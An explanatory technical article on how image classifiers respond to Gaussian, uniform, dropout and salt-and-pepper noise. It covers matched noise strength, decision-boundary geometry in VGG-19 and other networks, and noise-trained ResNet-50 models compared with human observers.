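# Perturbing trained networks with Gaussian, uniform, dropout and salt-and-pepper noise: what the different corruptions reveal about robustness

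## The four kinds of noise and how to compare their strength

To test a trained neural network with noise, researchers randomly change its input images or the intermediate values it computes, then count the extra mistakes it makes. The method is useful in practice because cameras and transmission lines also produce random errors, and it helps researchers study how a network organises information internally. The most common kinds of noise are Gaussian, uniform, dropout and salt-and-pepper. Classifiers tolerate some of these far better than others, partly because published tests often apply them at quite different strengths.

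### What a trained classifier computes

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as cat or fire engine. The picture is represented as a list of numbers, with three per pixel for red, green and blue in a colour image, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. From here on, each number runs from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), though image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255.

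The network processes this list in layers. Layer ℓ takes the output of the layer before it, a(ℓ−1), and computes

z(ℓ) = W(ℓ) a(ℓ−1) + b(ℓ), then a(ℓ) = φ(z(ℓ)).

W(ℓ) is a table of weights, b(ℓ) is a list of offsets, and φ is a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of a(ℓ) is the activation of one unit, and the whole list is that layer's representation of the image. A last weighted sum turns the final representation into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights and offsets using labelled examples. Afterwards they stay fixed, so in ordinary use the same image always gives the same scores.

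*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness, which noise tests aim to measure, as the probability that f(c(x)) = y. Here f is the classifier, x is an image, y is its correct class and c is a randomly chosen corruption, and the probability is averaged over images and corruptions. Clean accuracy is the same probability without c. Both are averages, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst small change that an attacker could tailor to one classifier.

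*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) instead adds Gaussian noise to the activations, leaving the image and the weights unchanged. The activations a(ℓ) become φ(z(ℓ)) + σξ, where ξ is a vector of independent standard normal values. It treats input noise as a special case of this, because any change to the image reaches layer ℓ as a change in its activations. But the earlier layers limit which changes can reach layer ℓ, and noise injected there directly can produce combinations of activations that no slightly altered image would produce. A network that fails under internal noise may therefore be failing in states it would never enter in use.

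### The formulas, and what each noise imitates

Write x for the original value of a pixel and x′ for the noisy one. The random draws are independent from pixel to pixel.

- Gaussian noise: x′ = x + ε, where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- Uniform noise: x′ = x + u, where u comes from the interval from −a to a, every value equally likely.
- Pixel dropout: x′ = 0 with probability p, and x′ = x otherwise.
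- Salt-and-pepper noise: x′ = 0 with probability p/2, x′ = 1 with probability p/2, and x′ = x otherwise.

Unit dropout applies the pixel-dropout rule to activations inside the network. Most software then scales up the remaining activations, which keeps the average activation steady but changes the variance.

Noise conventions differ between papers, which matters when comparing them. In *Autoencoders* (2020), the dropout parameter p is the probability of keeping a value, so p = 0.9 there is equivalent to p = 0.1 in this report. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) uses "uniform noise" to mean a blend, (1−t)x + tu with u between 0 and 1, which fades the picture as t grows, whereas additive uniform noise does not. It also draws salt-and-pepper noise separately for red, green and blue, which produces coloured specks. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026)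 applies one draw to all three channels, so its specks are pure black and white.

Gaussian noise imitates the random error of a sensor and its amplifier, and Hendrycks and Dietterich associate it with low light. Salt-and-pepper noise, which many papers call impulse noise, imitates bit errors in storage or transmission. Pixel dropout imitates scattered dead pixels. Uniform noise has the least plausible natural source. It resembles the error from rounding brightness to a limited number of levels, but rounding to 256 levels gives an a of only about 0.002, while a test at a = 0.1 corresponds to rounding to just six levels.

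Even the Gaussian version is a simplification. Song and Rodríguez Muñoz (2026), in *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)*, fitted a statistical model to pairs of clean and noisy smartphone photographs. In such photographs, the size of the error depends on the pixel's brightness, and errors at neighbouring pixels are correlated. Independent Gaussian noise of constant σ has neither property.

### Shifts in the average, and clipping

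Averaging thousands of copies of one image, each with freshly drawn noise, recovers the original if the noise is Gaussian or uniform, because positive and negative errors cancel. With pixel dropout the average is (1−p)x, a darker image. With salt-and-pepper noise it is (1−p)x + p/2, which has less contrast because every pixel moves a little towards mid-grey. At p = 0.1 both of these averages lose a tenth of their contrast, and pixel dropout also lowers an average brightness of 0.45 to 0.405.

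The dimming from pixel dropout can matter even though the speckle is more visible, because many units in a network respond to sums over a region, where the random errors mostly cancel but the shift remains. For example, in an image with pixel mean 0.45 and variance 0.06, pixel dropout at p = 0.1 lowers the average over a 16 by 16 pixel patch by about 0.045, with a random scatter of only about 0.01 around that shift. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 scatters the average by about 0.006 and does not shift it. A classifier that does badly under pixel dropout could therefore be reacting to the speckle, the dimming, or both, and its accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

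Clipping makes the two groups less distinct. Adding noise can push a pixel value below 0 or above 1, outside the range an image file can hold, so testers set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. At a pure black pixel, this cancels half of all Gaussian draws. The root-mean-square change there falls by 29%, from σ to σ/√2, and the average value rises by 0.4σ. Real cameras behave the same way. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017) reports that, for a Nexus 6P phone at a high sensitivity setting, the average of many clipped readings near black and white differs strongly from the true brightness.

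Clipped Gaussian noise makes black pixels lighter and white pixels darker on average, as salt-and-pepper noise does, and the resemblance grows with σ. Cohen and Gilmore test up to σ = 1.2, where about two thirds of the draws turn a mid-grey pixel pure black or pure white. As σ grows without limit, clipped Gaussian noise becomes salt-and-pepper noise with p = 1. The replacement noises need no clipping, and activations inside a network usually have no fixed upper limit to clip at.

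### Noise strength

A common yardstick for all of these is the mean squared change, the average of (x′ − x)² over draws and pixels. It is the noise strength. Before clipping, each formula takes a line to derive:

- For Gaussian noise the change is ε, and the mean of ε² is the variance, σ².
- For uniform noise the mean of u² is the integral of u²/(2a) from −a to a, which is a²/3.
- For pixel dropout the change is −x with probability p and zero otherwise, so the strength is p times the mean of x².
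- For salt-and-pepper noise the change is −x with probability p/2 and 1−x with probability p/2, so the strength is p times the mean of ½[x² + (1−x)²].

The last two depend on the image. For example, blacking out a black pixel changes nothing, while blacking out a white one makes the largest change possible.

Engineers often express the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 1, PSNR is 10·log₁₀(1/strength), so a lower PSNR means stronger noise. A drop of 10 decibels means ten times the strength, and a drop of 3 means about twice the strength. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017) gives the formula for colour images stored as whole numbers, with 255² in place of the 1 and the average taken over all three channels. The result in decibels is the same.

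For images with pixel mean 0.45 and variance 0.06, the mean of x² is 0.45² + 0.06 = 0.2625 and the mean of (1−x)² is 0.55² + 0.06 = 0.3625. The average of the two is 0.3125. If we ignore clipping, setting every noise to "0.1" gives the following.

| Noise | Strength at 0.1 | PSNR | Setting that matches Gaussian σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.010 | 20.0 dB | σ = 0.1 |
| Uniform | 0.0033 | 24.8 dB | a = 0.173 |
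| Pixel dropout | 0.026 | 15.8 dB | p = 0.038 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.031 | 15.1 dB | p = 0.032 |

Salt-and-pepper noise at 0.1 is about three times as strong as Gaussian noise at 0.1 and more than nine times as strong as uniform noise at 0.1. Published papers commonly use the same number for different kinds of noise, even though this doesn't make the tests equally severe. *HOLE* (2025) compares σ = 0.1 with p = 0.10, and *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) uses one list of numbers for both σ and a.

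The calculated PSNRs are close to those measured on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues measured the PSNR of their corruptions on 500 images per setting. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.03 gave 20.1 dB, compared with 20.3 dB predicted from the mean and variance above. Pixel dropout at p = 0.03 gave 21.5 dB, compared with a predicted 21.0 dB. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10 gave 20.3 dB, compared with a predicted 20 dB.

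The simple formula is inaccurate for strong Gaussian noise on ImageNet. The standard test set, Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C, grades each corruption in five steps of severity. At severity 5, Gaussian noise has σ = 0.38. Calculating from σ² gives 8.4 dB, but Zhang and colleagues measured 13.4 dB. Clipping explains some of the gap, since it cuts the noise strength for a mid-grey pixel from 0.144 to about 0.10. JPEG compression may explain the rest, because ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs and compression tends to smooth away fine noise. Even at the mildest step, where clipping hardly matters, the measured figure is 24.5 dB instead of the expected 21.9 dB. For files that have been processed in any way, it is safer to measure the noise strength than to calculate it from σ.

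Severity steps do not make noise types comparable either. In the CIFAR-10 measurements of Zhang and colleagues, Gaussian noise at severity 5 (20.3 dB) is about as strong as salt-and-pepper noise at severity 2 (20.5 dB). Salt-and-pepper noise at severity 5 measures 11.7 dB, about seven times the strength of Gaussian noise at the same severity. Zhang and colleagues chose the steps for their own corruptions, including salt-and-pepper, and warn that corruptions of the same severity are not necessarily equally difficult.

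Comparing the noises at matched strength removes this confusion and leaves only differences in how they distribute the change across pixels. Under the matched settings in the table, Gaussian noise alters practically every pixel, typically by about 0.1, while salt-and-pepper noise leaves almost 97% of pixels unchanged and alters the others by about 0.56. The total squared change is the same in both cases. If a classifier still fails far more often under one noise than the other, strength is not the explanation, and the tester can investigate isolated specks, lost contrast or the particular filters in the first layer.

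Noise strengths have to be matched again for each set of images. In a drawing of white lines on black, with 15% of the pixels white, pixel dropout has strength 0.15p and salt-and-pepper noise 0.5p. Salt-and-pepper noise is therefore more than three times as strong at the same p, whereas the two were nearly equal in the photographs of the worked example. Mean squared change is also only one possible measure of strength. It doesn't depend on where in the picture the changes fall, or on whether the three colour channels change together.

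### Measuring change inside the network

Accuracy changes only when the network's top predicted class changes. To detect damage before that point, researchers run each image through the network twice, once clean and once noisy, and compare the two representations, h and h′, at a chosen layer.

The relative error is the length of the difference divided by the length of the original, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖. Dividing by the original length is necessary because activations differ in scale between layers. Internal noise of σ = 0.1 may be trivial in a layer whose activations run into the tens but severe in one where they stay below 0.05. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between h and h′ as vectors, h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖). It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, replaces each activation with its rank from largest to smallest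 and correlates the ranks. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse.

Relative error, cosine similarity and rank correlation can disagree completely. If noise doubled every activation, cosine similarity and rank correlation would both be 1, but the relative error would be 100%. If the activations of a three-unit layer changed from (10.0, 10.1, 10.2) to (10.2, 10.1, 10.0), the relative error would be 1.6% and the cosine similarity 0.9999, but the rank correlation would be −1. High cosine similarities are less reassuring than they sound. When h and h′ have equal length and the relative error is e, the cosine similarity is 1 − e²/2, so a value of 0.98 means a relative error of 20%, and 0.90 means about 45%.

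Which measure matters depends on how the next stage of the network uses the numbers. Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs*, object to cosine distance because it ignores length, which carries part of the information about which regions are important in the image models they study. They also tested a system that cuts an image into 576 patches, scores each for importance and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 changed the scores by only 0.0016 on average, but it replaced 87% of the top 15 patches and moved the original 15 an average of 288 places in the ranking. The answers hardly got worse, because the replacement patches often showed nearly the same thing. The same noise did real harm once the system kept fewer patches, with less duplication among them.

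## Random noise and the distance to the decision boundary: VGG-19 on ImageNet

The amount of random noise a classifier tolerates on an image depends mostly on the image's distance from the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class switches. The relation is an exact formula for linear classifiers and a good approximation for deep networks. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, tested the approximation on VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on ImageNet. The same geometry implies that many types of noise should do nearly equal damage at matched strength, which gives a baseline for judging the differences observed in experiments.

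### A linear classifier

Suppose a two-class classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input value, and predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0, and an image x lies at distance r = |f(x)| / ‖w‖ from it. Adding noise ε to the image changes the score by w·ε, so only the part of the noise along w matters. The rest moves the image parallel to the boundary.

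If the noise is Gaussian, the part along w is a single normal draw with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The prediction changes when that draw carries the image more than r towards the boundary, which happens with probability

Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. For an image at r = 1, this comes to about 3 in 10 million at σ = 0.2, 0.04% at σ = 0.3, 1% at σ = 0.43 and 16% at σ = 1. Because the rise is so steep, a classifier can look immune to noise in a test with a few thousand draws and then start failing after a modest increase in σ.

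For an image with d input values, the length of a Gaussian noise vector is very close to σ√d. With a 224 by 224 colour image (d = 150,528) and σ = 0.43, that is about 167. So random noise 167 long flips the prediction one time in a hundred, while an adversarial perturbation, aimed straight at the boundary, flips it every time with a length of just over 1. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 1 alters each value by 0.0026, less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.43 is stronger than the severest step in ImageNet-C. (These figures ignore clipping.)

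### The square-root-of-d gap

For a 1% error rate, the ratio between the two lengths is √d/2.33, where d is the number of input values. The ratio grows with d because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. Only about 1/√d of its length lies along w.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers. They drew noise vectors of fixed length in random directions and looked for the greatest length that kept the error rate at or below a chosen level. For an error rate of 1%, they proved that this length is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the distance to the boundary. The exact Gaussian calculation gives 0.43√d, which is within that range.

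They also measured the gap on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, using classifiers that separate fours from fives. For a linear classifier, the average distance to the boundary was 0.08 and the average length of random noise at 1% error was 0.97, about 12 times as much. The formula also gives √784/2.33, or about 12. Second- and third-degree polynomial classifiers, which have curved boundaries, had ratios of about 11 and 10.5, so modest curvature barely changed the ratio.

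A year later, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to deep networks and to noise that is partly random and partly adversarial. They picked m random directions and searched for the smallest combination of them that changes the classification. If the decision boundary is flat enough, the length of this perturbation should be about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary, or 10 times when m is one hundredth of d. On 1,000 images per network, the measured length averaged 1.04 times the predicted length for VGG-19 and 1.10 times for a small network on CIFAR-10.

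These measurements stop at m = d/100, however. Purely random noise corresponds to m = 1, where the noisy image lies much further from the original and the proof requires a much flatter boundary. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a guarantee that holds with 80% probability requires the boundary between two classes to bend no more sharply than a sphere with a radius of about 820 million times r. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real networks may need far less flatness, but the purely random case has to be tested by experiment.

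### Noise of other shapes

Franceschi and colleagues studied this case with a wider range of noises. One family is uniform draws from an ℓp ball. The ℓp length of a vector v is (Σ|vᵢ|^p)^(1/p), and the unit ball contains every vector of length at most 1. (This p is unrelated to the replacement probability in salt-and-pepper noise.) With p = 2 the ball is a solid sphere. With p = ∞ it is a cube, and a draw from it is the uniform noise of the previous section.

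Franceschi and colleagues scale up a draw from the ball until the prediction changes with some small probability δ. Call the required scale R. Let D be the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, with its length measured in the same ℓp way. Their theorem for linear classifiers is

C₁ · d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂ ≤ R/D ≤ C₂ · d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂,

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and the constants C₁ and C₂ depend only on δ. If w points in a random direction, the middle factor d^(1/p)‖w‖_q/‖w‖₂ approaches 0.80√d for p = ∞, √d for p = 2 and √(2d ln d) for p = 1. With 150,528 values these are about 310, 388 and 1,890.

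The large figure for p = 1 reflects the attack used for comparison and does not mean that ℓ1 noise is especially mild. An attacker limited by ℓ1 length does best to put the whole change on the one input value with the largest weight, which takes very little ℓ1 length to reach the decision boundary.

The rule can also fail for some directions of w. If the classifier uses only one pixel value, only one coordinate of the uniform noise matters, and the gap between random and adversarial noise practically disappears.

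For Gaussian noise, their second theorem allows any covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly the noise varies at each pixel and how the errors at different pixels go together. With Σ scaled so that the variances add up to 1, the ratio of random to adversarial length lies between

‖w‖ / ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖ × 1/√(2 ln(1/δ)) and ‖w‖ / ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖ × 1/√(1 − √(3δ)).

At δ = 1% the two multipliers are 0.33 and 1.10. Independent noise of equal variance at every pixel gives ‖w‖/‖Σ^(1/2)w‖ = √d again. If the noise instead brightens or darkens the whole image by one random amount, and the classifier responds only to total brightness, the factor is 1 and random noise is about as damaging as an attack. The correlated errors that Song and Rodríguez Muñoz found in smartphone photographs lie between these extremes, so treating camera noise as independent could overstate a classifier's safety margin.

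Both theorems extend to networks whose boundary is locally almost flat. This condition is defined by two planes parallel to the boundary at the point nearest the image, at distances (1−γ)r and (1+γ)r from the image. Within some radius of the image, every point before the nearer plane must have the predicted class, and every point past the farther plane must have a different one. The bounds then hold with extra factors of 1−γ and 1+γ, and with the gradient of the score at the nearest boundary point in place of w. The radius must be as large as the noise, which can be hundreds of times r, so "locally" is a little misleading. But the result can still hold if the condition fails in rare directions, because random noise seldom points in them.

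### What VGG-19 did

Franceschi and colleagues began with a linear classifier that separates the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. For 1,000 images and a range of exponents p, they searched for the noise scale at which 1.5% of noise draws changed the prediction. A formula with one fitted constant, 0.72, closely matched the measurements across the range.

They then kept the constant at 0.72 and applied the formula to VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images. Its predictions again matched the measurements for every exponent tested. This is better evidence for the flat-boundary picture than a fresh fit would have been, because a constant fitted to a linear digit classifier had no obvious reason to work for a 19-layer network on photographs. However, they had to estimate the distance to the boundary with an attack algorithm, which can miss the nearest point, and any such error carries over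 into the prediction.

A further test rounded pixel values to fewer brightness levels, which introduces an error resembling uniform noise. The formula uses the distance to the boundary to predict the coarsest spacing between levels that a classifier should tolerate, which is 0.81√d times the smallest harmful change per pixel value. If an attacker could succeed by altering every value by a tenth of a brightness step, the classifier should tolerate a spacing of about 32 steps, which leaves eight levels, or 3 bits. On 8,000 ImageNet images the prediction was a good approximation, and for most images VGG-19 gave the same answer after rounding to around 3 bits.

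The rounded pictures look badly damaged, but the mean squared change is fairly small. A spacing of 32 steps corresponds to uniform noise with a ≈ 0.06, which produces roughly an eighth of the mean squared change of Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1.

The prediction was less accurate when Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to bright pixels. They made the variance at each pixel above a brightness threshold proportional to its brightness and fixed the total variance, so an image with few bright pixels received the same amount of noise in fewer places. At an error rate of 15%, the theory predicts a ratio of random to adversarial perturbation length between ½√d and 2√d. Across 30,000 ImageNet images, most results fell in or near this range, but images with many white pixels often exceeded the upper limit, which means VGG-19 tolerated more noise on them than predicted.

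Their explanation is that white pixels often belong to the background, so the direction of the noise is no longer unrelated to what the network uses. If VGG-19 relies little on backgrounds, noise there has less effect on its output. Clipping, where the software applies it, would also reduce the effect, because it weakens the noise at white pixels.

### Is ℓ1 noise salt-and-pepper noise?

The mathematics of ℓp balls suggests that noise from the ℓ1 ball is neither sparse nor a model of salt-and-pepper noise, although Franceschi and colleagues describe it as both. Their experiments may therefore not cover speckled corruption.

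*A probabilistic approach to the geometry of the ℓ_p^n-ball* (2005) shows how to draw uniformly from an ℓp ball using independent variables with density proportional to exp(−|t|^p). An equivalent method in *Large deviations for random matrices in the orthogonal group and Stiefel manifold* (2021) divides a vector of d such variables by its ℓp length and multiplies it by U^(1/d), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. For p = 1, the variables follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than the normal distribution. When d = 150,528, the vector's length barely varies between draws and U^(1/d) is almost exactly 1, so the noise added to each pixel value is very close to an independent Laplace draw.

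Laplace noise changes every pixel, most of them slightly. At matched strength in the photographs of the previous section, all of the squared change from salt-and-pepper noise falls in 3.2% of pixels. The most affected 3.2% of values account for about a third of the squared change under Laplace noise and about a fifth under Gaussian noise. By this measure, ℓ1 noise is much closer to Gaussian noise than to salt-and-pepper noise. It also has zero mean and does not depend on the pixel's original brightness, whereas salt-and-pepper noise can only brighten a black pixel and darken a white one. The formula's success at p = 1 is therefore not evidence about salt-and-pepper noise.

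### Why matched noises should act alike

For a linear classifier, the distribution of the noise at each pixel often makes little difference to the error rate. Suppose the noise values εᵢ are independent, with mean zero and the same variance σ². The component of the noise along w is Σwᵢεᵢ/‖w‖, which has mean zero and variance σ² whether the noise is Gaussian, uniform or Laplace. If the weights are spread over many pixels, this sum has many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal. The error rate is then close to Φ(−r/σ) for all three distributions.

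*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) states this for classifiers with any number of classes. The result covers any noise that is independent across input values and meets Lyapunov's condition, which in effect requires that a few terms do not dominate the sum.

The convergence is quick. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 mid-grey pixels weights of equal size, half positive and half negative, and Gaussian noise causes 1% errors. Uniform or salt-and-pepper noise of the same strength would also cause 1% errors, to within about 0.02 percentage points. So when experiments find large differences between noises, at least one of the assumptions must have failed.

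- **Unequal strength.** Two noises both set to "0.1" can differ ninefold in mean squared change, and the error rate responds steeply to σ.
- **A shifted average.** Pixel dropout darkens the image as a whole. At the setting that matches Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, the average change under pixel dropout is a vector about 7.6 long for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. If just 1% of that length points along w, the shift in the score is 0.076 in units of distance, nearly as large as the random scatter of 0.1. For salt-and-pepper noise the average change is about 3.1 long.
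- **Concentrated weights.** Take a classifier that looks at one pixel value of 0.45 and changes its answer once the value rises by 0.4. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 triggers the change about 3 times in 100,000. Uniform noise of the same strength never does, since it cannot move a value by more than 0.173. Salt-and-pepper noise at its matched setting turns the pixel white, and so changes the answer, 1.6% of the time.
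- **Nonlinear layers.** Each first-layer unit in VGG-19 sees a patch of only 3 by 3 pixels, and the network applies a nonlinear function before combining patches. Matched salt-and-pepper noise leaves about three quarters of these patches untouched and hits the others hard, while Gaussian noise disturbs all of them a little. The central limit theorem has hardly begun to work at nine pixels, so the difference in shape can survive into the later layers.

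### From error rates back to distances

The formula can also be inverted. If a linear classifier makes errors at rate μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the clean image is −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the boundary, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this to argue that adversarial perturbations need no special explanation. A 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 implies that the nearest error is only 0.23 away. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a typical noise vector at that σ has length 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

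To test whether networks follow the formula, they found the σ that produces 1% errors for each test image, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. They tested an ordinary and a noise-trained network on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most images lay close to the line for a linear classifier. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with its nearest errors farther away than the formula predicts.

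Individual images can fit the formula less well. For one photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any class found an error at only 0.024. Testing with random noise at that σ had not revealed how close this boundary was.

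Ford and colleagues also give a result that holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ, below one half, be the share of noisy copies of an image that fall in E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point of E is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The median distance equals this bound when E is everything on one side of a flat surface, and is smaller for any other shape with the same error rate. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

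This guarantee concerns the noisy copies and not the clean image. In principle, errors could form a distant shell that noise reaches but that leaves the clean image well protected. For the clean image the argument still rests on the measured resemblance to a flat boundary. (Randomized smoothing, the subject of a later section, uses a related calculation to certify a radius around an image within which the prediction cannot change.)

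To compare networks with the limit, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked every copy. All five networks came close to the limit, so at a given error rate the nearest errors could not be much further from the noisy images. Increasing that distance substantially requires a lower error rate in noise, and the required rate falls rapidly as the distance grows. Keeping the nearest error more than 5 away at σ = 0.6 would take an error rate below 1 in 10¹⁵.

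They used this as a check on proposed defences against adversarial attack, one that takes little computation. Several published defences had seemed to work only because they disrupted the gradients that attack algorithms follow. A defence that moved the boundary farther from the inputs should also have improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, but none of those they tested did.

An adversarially trained MNIST network is the main exception in these results. It resists small adversarial changes, apparently because it learned to threshold the pixels, treating each as either dark or light. It scored 78.2% under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network, and 27.5% under pepper noise at p = 0.2, compared with 81.4%. Thresholding removes small changes but leaves large ones at full size, so isolated specks lower the network's score sharply. This is the clearest case in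 these experiments of a nonlinear step disrupting the link between boundary distance and noise robustness.

### Newer measurements

Later work has mostly supported the flat-boundary picture at low noise and shown where it becomes less accurate. Han and colleagues used the network's gradients at the clean image to approximate the boundary with each rival class as a flat surface, then calculated the probability that Gaussian noise crosses none of these surfaces. For 50 CIFAR-10 images, this calculation took 2 seconds on a graphics processor, while estimating the probability by sampling 10,000 noisy copies per image took 20 minutes. The two results agreed well at small σ but diverged as σ grew. For networks trained to be more robust, they agreed up to higher σ, consistent with other evidence that such training makes a network closer to linear around each image.

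The gap between random and adversarial noise also appears outside classification. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a linear model that predicts a number from Gaussian inputs. It finds that, as the dimension grows, the performance lost by making the model robust to most random perturbations shrinks to zero, while the performance lost by making it robust to the worst perturbation does not.

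Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined the shape of the boundary most directly, in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the direction in which the boundary is closest, then the closest direction at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary usually stayed near in the directions between them. This is evidence against an early idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, and it agrees with the large connected error regions that Ford and colleagues drew.

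Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature at boundary points near 50 images, using a method that they say corrects errors in earlier estimates. The boundary curves much less along random directions than along adversarial ones. This helps explain why treating the boundary as flat can work for random noise, even in a network whose boundary is visibly curved elsewhere. Adversarial training flattened the boundary further.

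Even slight curvature can matter, though, because random noise has components in all directions and the effects of curvature along them add up. For noise of length 167, an average curvature of 0.00001 shifts the boundary by about 0.14, which is 14% of the distance in the example with r = 1. In ordinarily trained networks, Paiton and colleagues found that the average curvature near adversarial examples tends to be negative, so the boundary bends away from the image. If it keeps bending that way as far out as the noise reaches, such networks should withstand somewhat more random noise than the formula for a flat boundary predicts.

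## Training on one noise and testing on another: ResNet-50 and human observers

If decision boundaries are nearly flat, a network that tolerates one kind of pixel noise should tolerate others of the same strength. A network trained on noise can be an exception. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, until it recognised objects in uniform noise better than people do. Under salt-and-pepper noise, the same network's accuracy was barely above chance. Two years later, another group trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise and more than doubled its accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise. These results can both be right because the two groups used very different noise strengths and training methods.

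### People and pretrained networks under uniform noise

Geirhos and colleagues showed people a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask that limits further visual processing. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 categories, such as dog, truck or bottle, so guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. Twelve experiments, each with a different distortion, produced 82,880 trials from groups of three to six observers. VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, did the same task. These networks give probabilities for 1,000 classes, so the experimenters added up the probabilities belonging to each of the 16 categories and took the category with the largest total as the answer.

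The uniform-noise experiment used greyscale pictures with contrast cut to 30% and noise added at eight levels, from a = 0 to a = 0.9. People were more robust than all three networks by a wide margin. An earlier version, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), gives exact figures for a slightly older set of networks. Between no noise and a = 0.1, human accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.1%, while VGG-16 fell from 89.9% to 44.0%, GoogLeNet from 81.7% to 34.0% and AlexNet from 70.0% to 19.3%.

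The networks' answers also became concentrated in fewer categories. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the answers, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in category i. Entropy is 4 bits when all 16 categories are equally common and 0 when every answer is the same. For humans it stayed close to 4 bits as the noise grew. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for nearly every picture, and in the 2017 experiments AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave only that answer from a = 0.6 upwards. Because the test had equal numbers of pictures from each category, a network that always answers "bottle" scores 6.25%.

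A network's confidence does not reliably reveal the failure, because all three pretrained networks became more confident again at some of the higher noise levels, ResNet-152 most of all. Sampling answers from the network's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable category, does not fix the failure. At a = 0.1, spreading a ResNet-50's answers across categories as evenly as human answers reduced its accuracy to below 10%.

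### Specialists that failed on each other's noise

Geirhos and colleagues next tested whether networks could learn to handle the distortions. They trained ResNet-50 models from scratch on the 16 categories, one model per distortion, choosing the strength for each training picture at random from the levels in the test. Wherever human data existed, each model beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. So neither the architecture nor the training method prevents a network from recognising objects in heavy noise.

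High accuracy on one noise did not carry over to the other. At the intermediate strength used for the comparison, the model trained specifically on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, as was the uniform-noise model on salt-and-pepper noise. Two other models were each trained on every distortion except one of these two noises, so their training included the other. They reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the noise left out, compared with more than 70% for a model trained specifically on it. Limited capacity does not explain this, since each of these two models reached high accuracy on all eight distortions in its training.

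A difference in noise strength does not explain the failure well either. On these low-contrast pictures, salt-and-pepper noise from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5 has a mean squared change of about 0.026 to 0.13, while the uniform noise used in training reached about 0.16, even after clipping. The network trained on uniform noise had therefore been exposed to noise as strong as most of the salt-and-pepper range, so what it learned must have depended on how the noise spreads its change across pixels.

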